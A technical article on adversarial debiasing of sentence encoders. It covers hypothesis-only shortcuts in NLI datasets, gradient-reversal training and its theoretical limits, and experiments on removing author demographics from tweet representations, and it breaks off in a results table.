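# Adversarial debiasing of sentence encoders

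## Natural language inference, sentence encoders and the hypothesis-only shortcut

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network to leave some piece of information out of its internal summary of the input. Researchers train the network alongside a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to recover that information from the summary, and they reward the network when the adversary fails. The information is often a shortcut (many papers call it a bias or an artifact), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not by the reasoning the task requires. Much of the work on language applies the method to sentence encoders, networks that turn one sentence into one vector. Researchers disagree about whether this training removes the shortcut from the vector or only changes it into a form that the particular adversary cannot detect.

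### One premise, three hypotheses

Adversarial debiasing of sentence encoders is tested mainly on natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true.

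In principle, the hypothesis alone should not determine the label. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrates this with the hypothesis that two children are swimming in a pool. The label is entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming there, contradiction if it describes two women swimming there, and neutral if it describes two girls playing basketball.

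The datasets fall short of this because of how they were collected. To build the Stanford corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. They collected 570,152 labelled pairs, evenly balanced across the three labels. About 2,500 workers took part, averaging nearly 230 sentences each. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure for MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched"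 one from the other five.

People who write that many sentences to order fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) show several of these habits in the hypotheses written for one SNLI premise, about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis makes the details vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one adds a purpose that isn't in the premise ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction adds a "not". To find such patterns across the whole training set, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" went with entailment, modifiers and "because" with neutral, and "nobody", "no" and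 "never" with contradiction. Contradiction also went with "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo, and with "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue to the label, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which showed SNLI's workers the two-dogs example above. That example already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

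### Guessing the label without the premise

Three groups independently measured the size of this hypothesis-only shortcut in 2018. Each trained a classifier on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. Tsuchiya used the simplest model, Naive Bayes, which multiplies together the probabilities of single words given each label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, a full neural NLI model, but removed the half that processes the premise.

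| Classifier (hypothesis only) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, single words | 63.3% | – | – |
| fastText, words and word pairs | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| InferSent's encoder | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | about 35% | about 35% |

Naive Bayes ignores word order and still comes within six points of the neural encoder, so most of the SNLI shortcut seems to come from word choice. The shortcut is a large collection of weak or rare cues, which makes it hard to list and delete. Poliak and colleagues scored each word *w* by the share of its occurrences that carry a label *l*, p(*l*|*w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*). "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, but it occurred only 52 times.

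The problem persists in later work. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) fine-tuned a far larger pretrained model, T5-XXL, on hypotheses alone. The model reached 70.9% accuracy on SNLI and 64.2% on MNLI. The SNLI figure is about the same as in 2018, but the MNLI figure is almost nine points higher, so the older classifiers probably missed much of the label information in MNLI's hypotheses. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI correctly labeled 82% (Naive Bayes) and 88% (BERT) of GPT-4's hypotheses.

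Some cues in a hypothesis are legitimate. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined asks about properties of the participants in an event, and their classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Those answers reflect knowledge about the world, even though the classifier reached them without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues likewise point out that a dog really is an animal, and that artifacts do not make any single example wrong; the problem is the skewed mix of examples.

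### SNLI-hard and HANS

SNLI-hard is one of two test sets that recur in the later experiments. Gururangan and colleagues made it by keeping only the SNLI test pairs that their fastText classifier got wrong. Three strong models of the time, all with access to both sentences, scored between 92% and 94% on the easy pairs and between 69% and 73% on the hard ones. However, this filtering targets only the cues that one classifier learned, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that filtering can also create new cues. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

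HANS tests for a different shortcut, which depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The training data encourage this, since 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 break it. To test their suspicion, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It covers three versions of the rule: the hypothesis can be any set of words from the premise, an unbroken stretch of it, or a complete grammatical unit of it. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. All four models they tried did almost perfectly where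 the rule works, but mostly scored below 10% where it fails. BERT did best on the word-overlap cases, but scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

An adversary that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Removing the hypothesis-only shortcut is therefore no reason to expect a better score on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on that overlap.

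### InferSent and the joint encoder

InferSent is the model in most of the adversarial experiments on NLI. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, built it to produce general-purpose sentence vectors, and used NLI as the training task because they thought it would force the vectors to capture meaning. It works as follows:

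1. Each word becomes a 300-dimensional GloVe vector, a ready-made word representation learned from web text. These vectors stay fixed during training.

2. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network, goes through the sentence once in each direction. At every word *t* it joins the two resulting states into one vector, *h*ₜ.

3. Max pooling keeps, for each of the 4,096 dimensions, the largest value found at any word: *u*ₖ = maxₜ *h*ₜ,ₖ. Sentences of any length thus end up as vectors of the same size, and a single telling word can leave its mark wherever it stands.

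4. With *u* for the premise and *v* for the hypothesis, the model concatenates the two vectors, their absolute difference and their element-wise product, [*u*; *v*; |*u* − *v*|; *u* ∗ *v*], and passes the result to a small classifier with three outputs.

This reached 84.5% on the SNLI test set. The original shares one encoder between premise and hypothesis, whereas the later debiasing work on SNLI uses a separate encoder for each.

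The model does not combine the two sentences until step 4, so the hypothesis vector *v* cannot contain anything about the premise. If a classifier can predict the NLI label from *v*, it must be exploiting the hypothesis-only shortcut. BERT, when fine-tuned for NLI, instead processes the premise and hypothesis together and produces one vector for the pair. That vector should predict the label, so a high score does not show whether the prediction came from comparing the sentences or from a cue in the hypothesis, such as the word "nobody". This is much of the reason early experiments kept encoding the sentences separately, even though joint models were already more accurate.

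### Probes, leakage and the level of chance

A probe is a new classifier that researchers train on the output of a frozen encoder, one whose weights no longer change, to find out what can still be read from that output. Some papers call it an "attacker" or "bias classifier". The frozen-encoder test applies a probe to a debiased encoder. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) froze their debiased encoders and trained a new classifier to predict the NLI label from the hypothesis vector alone. The probe has to be new because the encoder was trained to make the old adversary fail, so that failure shows little about what another classifier could do.

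Leakage is the probe's accuracy above chance on whatever the training was meant to remove. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, so it depends on how the labels are distributed. On SNLI it is about 34%, but merging neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailment" label raises it to 66% without changing any sentence. A probe accuracy reported without this majority baseline is therefore close to meaningless. Tsuchiya's classifier scored 56.7% on SICK, an older and smaller NLI dataset, by answering "neutral" almost every time. Since 56.7% of SICK's test pairs are neutral, that score amounts to zero leakage. So does the 85.3% that Poliak and colleagues report on a dataset of adjective-noun pairs, as do their results on three more of their ten datasets.

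### Presence, use and generalisation

An adversary acts on what a sentence vector contains, but the usual complaint about shortcuts is about what models do with them. Papers readily infer from a shortcut's presence in the representation that the model uses it, and then that the model generalises badly because of it. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A probe can find the hypothesis-only shortcut even in an encoder that never learned it. As a control, Belinkov and colleagues ran the frozen-encoder test on an encoder with random weights, and the probe still reached 63.26%, about 29 points above the majority baseline. Presumably the fixed GloVe vectors carry enough word identity through the random network for the probe to learn the cues itself.

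To show that a model uses a cue, one has to change the input and see how the prediction changes. Tsuchiya took two LSTM models trained on normal SNLI pairs and tested them with every word of the premise replaced by a placeholder. On the pairs that were easy for his hypothesis-only classifier, they still scored 66.0% and 56.7%, where chance was about 37%. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) similarly tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with uninformative premises. The model's accuracy on hard hypotheses fell below chance, as one would expect if misleading cues in the hypothesis were influencing its predictions. Both results show what a model relies on when the premise is uninformative, but they don't show that it ignores an informative one.

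To address that gap, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Models given both sentences largely followed the edit, despite a strong cue in the hypothesis. They concluded that a high hypothesis-only score describes the dataset and does not justify claims about full models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and datasets but found that some full models do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data, which seems the safer conclusion.

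The cleanest test of generalisation uses an artificial dataset from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), by Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues. The premise entails the hypothesis whenever their first letters match, but in the training data every entailed hypothesis also ends in the letter *c*. An ordinary model learned to rely on the *c* and failed on test data without it.

The shortcut's effect is harder to isolate in real datasets. The same authors' InferSent model, trained on SNLI, scored 84.2% on the ordinary SNLI test set, 68.0% on SNLI-hard and 45.9% on matched MNLI. The shortcut surely explains some of these drops, but MNLI also uses text such as government reports and telephone calls instead of photo captions, which would hurt even a model that had learned no shortcut. The cause of a model's failures is open to debate even on HANS, which was built to isolate one cause. A model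 that works from parse trees did markedly better on two of the three rules than two other models trained on the same MNLI data, so architecture matters as well as the cues in the training data. McCoy and colleagues nonetheless attributed most of BERT's failure to the training data, because other tests had shown that BERT can tell a subject from an object, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

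## How a representation is trained against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing is based on the idea that a model cannot use information its representation lacks. Researchers adapted the method from image generation, through work on domain adaptation and fairness.

### From generated images to censored representations

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise ε into images. A discriminator D looks at real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. The two play the game

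min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(ε)))]

where x is a real image and E[·] is an average. The discriminator gains by telling the two sources apart, and the generator gains when it fails. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at the solution the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator answers ½ every time. The failure of a good enough classifier therefore shows that two distributions are the same.

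Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, applied this idea to a network's internal representation. They had labelled examples from one domain and only unlabelled examples from the domain where the network would be used. In one experiment, the labelled images were handwritten digits on a plain background, and the unlabelled ones were digits blended into colour photographs. They added a second classifier that predicted which domain an image came from, and trained the rest of the network to increase its error, so that the digit classifier would have to use features common to both domains. Accuracy on the blended digits rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled blended digits. The method failed to adapt a network from the plain digits to photographed house numbers.

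Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the domain with an attribute that a decision should not depend on, such as gender when predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. They describe the adversary as an adaptive measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute. They trace the idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it to learn codes whose units carry no information about one another.

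Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, extended the method to attributes with more than two values, as NLI requires. They used it to hide age or gender in personal records, the source language in machine translation, and the lighting in photographs of faces. They also worked out how adversarial training affects the information in the representation.

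### The objective and one training step

All the debiasing versions share three parts. An encoder E turns the input x into a representation *h* = E(x), a task classifier C predicts the label *y* from *h*, and an adversary A predicts the shortcut *z* from *h*. Each classifier has a cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. With L_task and L_adv for the two losses, the objective is

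min over E and C, max over A: L_task − λ · L_adv

L_adv has a minus sign, so maximizing over A gives the adversary that predicts *z* best, while the encoder's objective improves as that adversary's predictions get worse. The weight λ sets how much this counts relative to task accuracy. Without the task loss, the encoder could output the same vector for every input, a trivial solution that Edwards and Storkey point out defeats any adversary.

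NLI datasets have no annotations marking which examples contain a shortcut. Belinkov and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to predict the NLI label from the hypothesis vector, the same task they later gave their probe, so in their case *z* and *y* are the same label.

The objective is awkward for standard training software, which moves every parameter downhill on one loss. Here the adversary has to go down L_adv while the encoder goes up it. Ganin and Lempitsky's solution was gradient reversal, a layer with no parameters of its own between the encoder and the adversary. One training step with it goes as follows, where μ is the learning rate and θ stands for the parameters of each part:

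1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into representations *h*.

2. The task classifier predicts *y* from *h*, which gives L_task.

3. The reversal layer passes *h* on unchanged. The adversary predicts *z* from it, which gives L_adv.

4. Going backward, both classifiers take an ordinary step down their own loss: θ_C ← θ_C − μ · ∂L_task/∂θ_C and θ_A ← θ_A − μ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_A.

5. Backpropagation also computes ∂L_adv/∂*h*, the direction in which a change to *h* would raise the adversary's loss fastest. The reversal layer multiplies this gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder.

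6. The encoder combines it with the gradient from the task classifier and takes its own step: θ_E ← θ_E − μ · (∂L_task/∂θ_E − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_E).

Without the minus sign, the encoder would learn to make *z* easier to predict. The layer computes R(*h*) = *h* in the forward pass but has the derivative −λ in the backward pass. No real function has both properties, so the three parts are not jointly descending a single loss, and the usual expectation that training will converge doesn't automatically apply.

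At λ = 0, the adversary only measures the encoder and has no influence on it. As λ grows, the encoder gives up more accuracy on the task to raise the adversary's loss. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ during training according to λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where *p* is the fraction of training completed. The weight starts at 0 because the signal from an adversary that has just started learning is mostly noise. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Very large weights can ruin the model. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that with λ above 5, the model no longer did better than chance on the main task.

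Values of λ from different papers aren't always comparable. In Ganin and Lempitsky's updates, λ affects only the encoder. The longer journal version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), also multiplies the adversary's step by λ, so a small λ slows the adversary's learning too. Belinkov and colleagues use two weights, one on the whole adversarial loss and another on the reversed gradient only, so the product of the two scales the adversarial gradient that reaches their encoder.

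### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

The case for the method rests on a short calculation. Let *p*(*z*|*h*) be the true probability of each value of the shortcut given the representation, and *q*(*z*|*h*) the probability that the adversary assigns. The adversary's expected loss splits into two parts:

L_adv = H(*z*|*h*) + E[KL(*p*(*z*|*h*) ‖ *q*(*z*|*h*))]

H(*z*|*h*) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about *z* that remains for someone who knows *h*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. The lowest loss any adversary can reach is therefore H(*z*|*h*), and a perfect adversary reaches it by outputting the true probabilities. Xie and colleagues prove this and substitute it into the game, which leaves a problem for the encoder alone:

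min over E: H(*y*|*h*) − λ · H(*z*|*h*)

The mutual information between representation and shortcut, I(*h*;*z*) = H(*z*) − H(*z*|*h*), is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces the uncertainty about *z*. The encoder cannot change H(*z*), which depends only on how common each value of *z* is in the data. Raising H(*z*|*h*), which is the loss of a perfect adversary, therefore lowers the mutual information by the same amount. If the mutual information falls to zero, *h* and *z* are independent, and no probe can predict *z* from *h* better than chance.

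An imperfect adversary offers much less. Its loss is higher than H(*z*|*h*) by the size of the KL term, so

I(*h*;*z*) = H(*z*) − L_adv + KL term ≥ H(*z*) − L_adv

The loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the representation. On SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, H(*z*) is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the adversary's loss is also 1.10, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any vector, so the hypothesis vector may still contain information about the label. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes a similar point about generative adversarial networks, where an imperfect discriminator gives a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions, and the bound is exact only if the discriminator is optimal.

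The encoder can push this lower bound down by removing information about *z*, or by leaving the information in place and widening the gap between its adversary and a perfect one. The training objective rewards both equally, so the adversary's loss alone does not show which has happened. Ganin and Lempitsky found that a high error in their domain classifier went along with successful adaptation, but they could check this against accuracy on the new domain.

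Even with a perfect adversary, removing an attribute may hurt performance on the task. Xie and colleagues distinguish a win-win equilibrium, where the unwanted attribute is unrelated to the task, from a competing one, where it helps predict the label. Lighting, for example, is unrelated to whose face is in a photograph, so an encoder can discard it without hurting face recognition. A shortcut always belongs to the competing case, because by definition it predicts the label in the training data. Reducing the mutual information to zero would require the encoder to stop encoding give-away words such as "nobody", which the model needs to understand the sentence.

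The guarantee also depends on two conditions, which Goodfellow and colleagues state for their own game. The adversary must be able to express any dependence between *h* and *z*, and it must reach its optimum after every change to the encoder. Goodfellow and colleagues say that training the discriminator to completion at each step takes too much computation to be practical and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset, so they take one discriminator step for every generator step. Edwards and Storkey also call a fully optimised adversary unrealistic.

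### Dependence that the adversary cannot express

Suppose an encoder stores *z* as the product of two components of *h*, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The representation then determines the shortcut completely, but a linear adversary takes a weighted sum of the components and cannot compute their product. It minimizes cross-entropy by setting both weights to zero and predicting a probability of 50% every time. The gradient of its loss with respect to *h* is then also zero, so the adversarial loss no longer changes the encoder. An adversary with a hidden layer could learn the product and recover *z*.

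The theory behind domain-adversarial training makes this limit explicit. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues start from the H-divergence, where H is now a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear ones:

d_H = 2 · max over η in H of |Pr_source[η(*h*) = 1] − Pr_target[η(*h*) = 1]|

This divergence is twice the largest difference between the two domains that any classifier η in the class can find. If it is zero, no classifier in the class can tell the domains apart, but one outside the class still might. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that, in practice, a strong adversary may still recover what an encoder hid from a weak one.

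A limited adversary can be enough if the aim is only to control the model's own decisions. Edwards and Storkey show that a classifier's rates of positive decisions for two groups differ by at most half the H-divergence, provided the classifier belongs to H. For a related reason, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues ask that the adversary's class include every function the label predictor could compute. A linear adversary at its optimum could thus protect against a linear label predictor even if a stronger classifier could still recover *z* from the representation. The bound doesn't carry over directly to InferSent, though, because its task classifier also receives the premise vector, while the hypothesis-only adversary does not.

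The classifiers that researchers use to check the result have the same limit. On their fairness datasets, Xie and colleagues trained an adversary with three layers, then tested the finished representations with logistic regression, which is linear. This probe predicted the attribute about as well as always guessing its most common value. That is good evidence against a linear trace of the attribute, but a more flexible probe might have found more.

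### An adversary that never catches up

An adversary that is expressive enough can also fail because the encoder keeps changing. A small example, worked out here from the update rules above, illustrates this. Let *z* be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The encoder has a single weight *w* and outputs *h* = *wz*. The adversary has a single weight *a* and gives *z* = +1 the probability σ(*ah*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). There is no task loss. Whenever *w* is not zero, the sign of *h* determines *z*, and the adversary can predict *z* perfectly if *a* has the same sign as *w*.

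The loss is the same for both values of *z*:

L_adv = ln(1 + e^(−*aw*))

Suppose both weights change continuously, as if the steps were infinitely small. Write *s* for 1/(1 + e^(*aw*)), which is always positive, and *k* for the reversal weight. The adversary goes down the loss and the encoder goes up it:

d*a*/d*t* = *s* · *w*

d*w*/d*t* = −*k* · *s* · *a*

It follows that

d/d*t* (*k* · *a*² + *w*²) = 2*k* · *a* · *s* · *w* − 2*w* · *k* · *s* · *a* = 0

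The quantity *k* · *a*² + *w*² never changes, so the pair (*a*, *w*) travels round an ellipse for ever. For *k* = 1 the ellipse is a circle. Starting from *a* = 0 and *w* = 1, the first half of the circuit looks like this:

| Time | *a* | *w* | Adversary's probability for the right answer | Adversary's accuracy | Fresh probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | undecided | 100% |
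| 1.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.76 | 1 | 0 | 50% | undecided | 50% |
| 5.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| 6.48 | 0 | −1 | 50% | undecided | 100% |

At first the adversary learns the code, and the reversed gradient shrinks *w*. At time 3.76 *w* reaches zero and the shortcut is gone. But *a* is at its largest then, so the gradient keeps decreasing *w*, which turns negative. The code now has the opposite sign, and the adversary gets every example wrong. By the time it has unlearned its old rule, *w* is −1 and the shortcut is back at full strength. The second half of the cycle repeats the first with all the signs reversed, and at time 12.97 *w* and *a* are back at their starting values.

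Over a full circuit, the adversary gets every example right for 58% of the time and every example wrong for the other 42%, so its average accuracy is 58%, not far from chance. A fresh probe trained on the frozen encoder scores 100% except at the two moments when *w* passes through zero, because it only has to learn which sign stands for which value. Increasing the reversal weight doesn't help. With *k* = 4, the circuit takes about half as long, but *w* still swings between 1 and −1.

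A loss above H(*z*) always means that the adversary is short of its optimum, because it could get a loss of H(*z*) by ignoring *h*. Here H(*z*) is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss from always answering 50%, and the adversary's loss climbs to 0.97 at time 5.12. But a loss at or below H(*z*) doesn't show that the adversary is at its optimum, because the loss is exactly 0.69 at the start, when the adversary has learned nothing and the representation reveals *z* completely.

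With *k* = 1, these are the equations of the "Dirac-GAN", which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) devised in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* as a minimal case of adversarial training that does not converge. Their generator places all its output at a single point, the real data sit at zero, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. They proved that the sum of the two squared parameters stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. With finite steps, the parameters spiral outward at any learning rate if both players update at once, but settle into stable cycles if they take turns. Gradient reversal updates both players in the same pass, so it produces the outward spiral. In the example above, each step multiplies *k* · *a*² + *w*² by 1 + *k* · μ² · *s*². *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves the same circling for a newer form of the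 game, so the problem isn't limited to the 2014 loss.

Training the adversary to its optimum at every step would not fix the problem in this example. For any nonzero *w*, the ideal *a* is infinitely large and the adversary's loss is then zero. Because the loss is the same at *w* = 1 and *w* = 0.01, the encoder gets no gradient that would make *w* smaller. Edwards and Storkey describe a milder form of this problem in real networks, where the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too competent and uninformative ones if it is not competent enough. They tried skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy exceeded, say, 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, and report that this sometimes helped.

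Mescheder and colleagues found that their example converges if noise is added to the data or the discriminator is penalised for a steep slope. A penalty of (γ/2) · *a*² on the adversary makes this example converge too. The quantity *k* · *a*² + *w*² then shrinks at the rate 2*k* · γ · *a*², and the pair spirals towards *a* = 0 and *w* = 0, where the shortcut is gone. However, *w* only approaches zero, and while it is nonzero, a probe that rescales its input can still recover *z* perfectly, because nothing else in this representation varies. In a real sentence vector, other content might obscure such a small difference.

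Larger networks can also circle. In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analysed gradient reversal as a game between the encoder and the two classifiers, and noted that such games can end in periodic orbits. They showed that ordinary gradient descent can lose its guarantee of convergence unless the learning rate stays below a bound. Replacing it with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow the continuous path more accurately, improved results by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations. Their guarantee assumes a strict equilibrium nearby. The one-dimensional example has none, so a more accurate method would only follow the circle more closely.

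The example proves that an adversary can fail while the shortcut remains, but it leaves out the task loss and the thousands of other dimensions in a real encoder, so it doesn't show how often this happens or why. Elazar and Goldberg found the same failure on real text, using a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary. Because the architectures matched, the adversary was not too simple to express the dependence, and incomplete training is a likelier cause. But their adversary's accuracy stayed near chance instead of swinging between always right and always wrong, so their encoder was probably not moving in one simple circle.

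## Removing author demographics from tweets

Some early work on text treated an adversary's near-chance accuracy as evidence that the information was gone. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a network to predict the rating in a customer review while hiding the reviewer's age, sex and country. Without adversarial training, a classifier identified the country 53.4% of the time. Adversarial training lowered the adversary's accuracy to 22.1%, close to the 20.0% expected from always giving the same answer, and the network predicted ratings as well as before. They took the lower score as a gain in privacy and did not train a new classifier on the finished representation.

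Two papers later that year trained a new classifier to attack the frozen representation. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, used one classifier as the adversary during training and an identical new one for the attack, and measured privacy only by the new one's accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg ran the same kind of check on tweets and compared the new classifier's score directly with the adversary's.

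### Tasks, attributes and balanced data

Elazar and Goldberg were worried about hiring and credit decisions but knew of no public data for those, so they chose two harmless tasks whose labels come from the tweets themselves. In the sentiment task, the network predicts whether a tweet contained positive or negative emojis, which they had deleted. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet mentioned another user, after they had deleted any mentions.

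The attributes to remove were race, gender and age, each reduced to two values. The race labels come from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. An earlier model had used each author's location and the words of the tweet to distinguish African-American English from Standard American English in this corpus. Elazar and Goldberg used these categories as proxies for Black and white authors, so "race" here largely means dialect. They describe the corpus as an extreme case because its labels depend heavily on the language of the tweets. The gender and age labels cover 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

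The encoder is a one-layer LSTM, and its final state, a vector of 300 numbers, is the representation. The task classifier and the adversary are small networks with one hidden layer each, and the adversary acts on the encoder through gradient reversal. For the frozen-encoder test, Elazar and Goldberg trained a probe with the adversary's architecture on the same roughly 160,000 tweets used to train the encoder, then tested it on the same 10,000 development tweets. They call this the worst possible scenario for the probe, because the encoder was trained against the adversary on those same training tweets.

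"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data" (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) balances its tweets so that each attribute value is equally common under each task label. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%, and the attribute doesn't help predict the label, so in principle an encoder could discard it without losing task accuracy. Encoders trained without an adversary still captured it. A probe recovered race from the sentiment encoder with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a network trained to predict race directly from the tweets. The problem also occurs in larger models. Probes of DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, recovered race with 84.7% accuracy and gender and age with about 67%.

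### The probe's score and the adversary's

With the adversary added, its accuracy on sentiment and race soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there for the rest of training. After 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%. The probe reached 56.0% on the same encoder. The other combinations of task and attribute gave the same kind of result:

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
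|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training worked best on race in the sentiment task, where it cut leakage from 14.5 points above chance to 6.0, a reduction of almost 60%. It removed about 40% of the leakage of race in the mention task, and only about a fifth for age and a sixth for gender. With 10,000 test tweets, the sampling error is about half a point, too small to explain the remaining leakage. Six points above chance is little help in guessing the race of the author of one tweet, but it could add up for someone who has hundreds of tweets by the same person.

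Elazar and Goldberg report a score of 49.0% for the adversary in their text, but their table gives the gap between probe and adversary as 5.0 points, and 56.0 minus 5.0 is 51.0. They seem to have calculated the gap from each score's distance to 50%, since a two-way classifier that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right. The probe is then 6 points from chance and the adversary 1, which gives the 5.0-point gap and agrees with the text. In another configuration, the probe scored 42.8% and the gap was 6.7 points. Plain subtraction would put that adversary at an implausible 36.1%, which supports this reading. The same calculation puts the adversary for race in the mention task 3.9 points from chance, somewhat further than "around 50%" suggests.

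Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race test with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the probe did even better, at 59.7%. This test is more realistic because a deployed model encodes new text.

They concluded that the adversary's score during training is not evidence that the information has been removed, and that only a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data, can check whether it has. We can therefore infer little from Li and colleagues' 22.1% about how well a new classifier would have identified the reviewers' countries. Coavoux and colleagues add that a single probe's failure is not sufficient evidence either, because a private representation should resist every method of recovering the information.

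### When the attribute predicts the label

Balanced data are rare outside experiments, so Elazar and Goldberg also built versions of the data in which the attribute correlates with the task label. In their example, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones, which makes gender a shortcut for predicting sentiment. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have predicted the attribute from the sentiment encoded in the vector.

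Without adversarial training, the probe recovered race from the sentiment encoder with 73.5% accuracy, nine points more than on balanced data. Adversarial training lowered this to 60.6%. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 76.8%, still far above the 67.4% that the same kind of network achieved on balanced data, where race did not help predict sentiment. The classifier was therefore probably still using the link between race and sentiment, although only a test on balanced tweets could confirm that.

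### Bigger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Perhaps the adversary was just too weak. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied the reversal weight λ between 0.5 and 5, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once. The adversaries in such an ensemble start from different random weights, in the hope that each will pick up a different trace of the attribute. With *k* of them, the encoder's objective becomes

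L_task − λ · (L_adv,1 + … + L_adv,*k*)

The table gives the probe's accuracy for some of these configurations. The probe itself kept its 300 hidden units throughout.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) | Race (sentiment), unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 73.5% |
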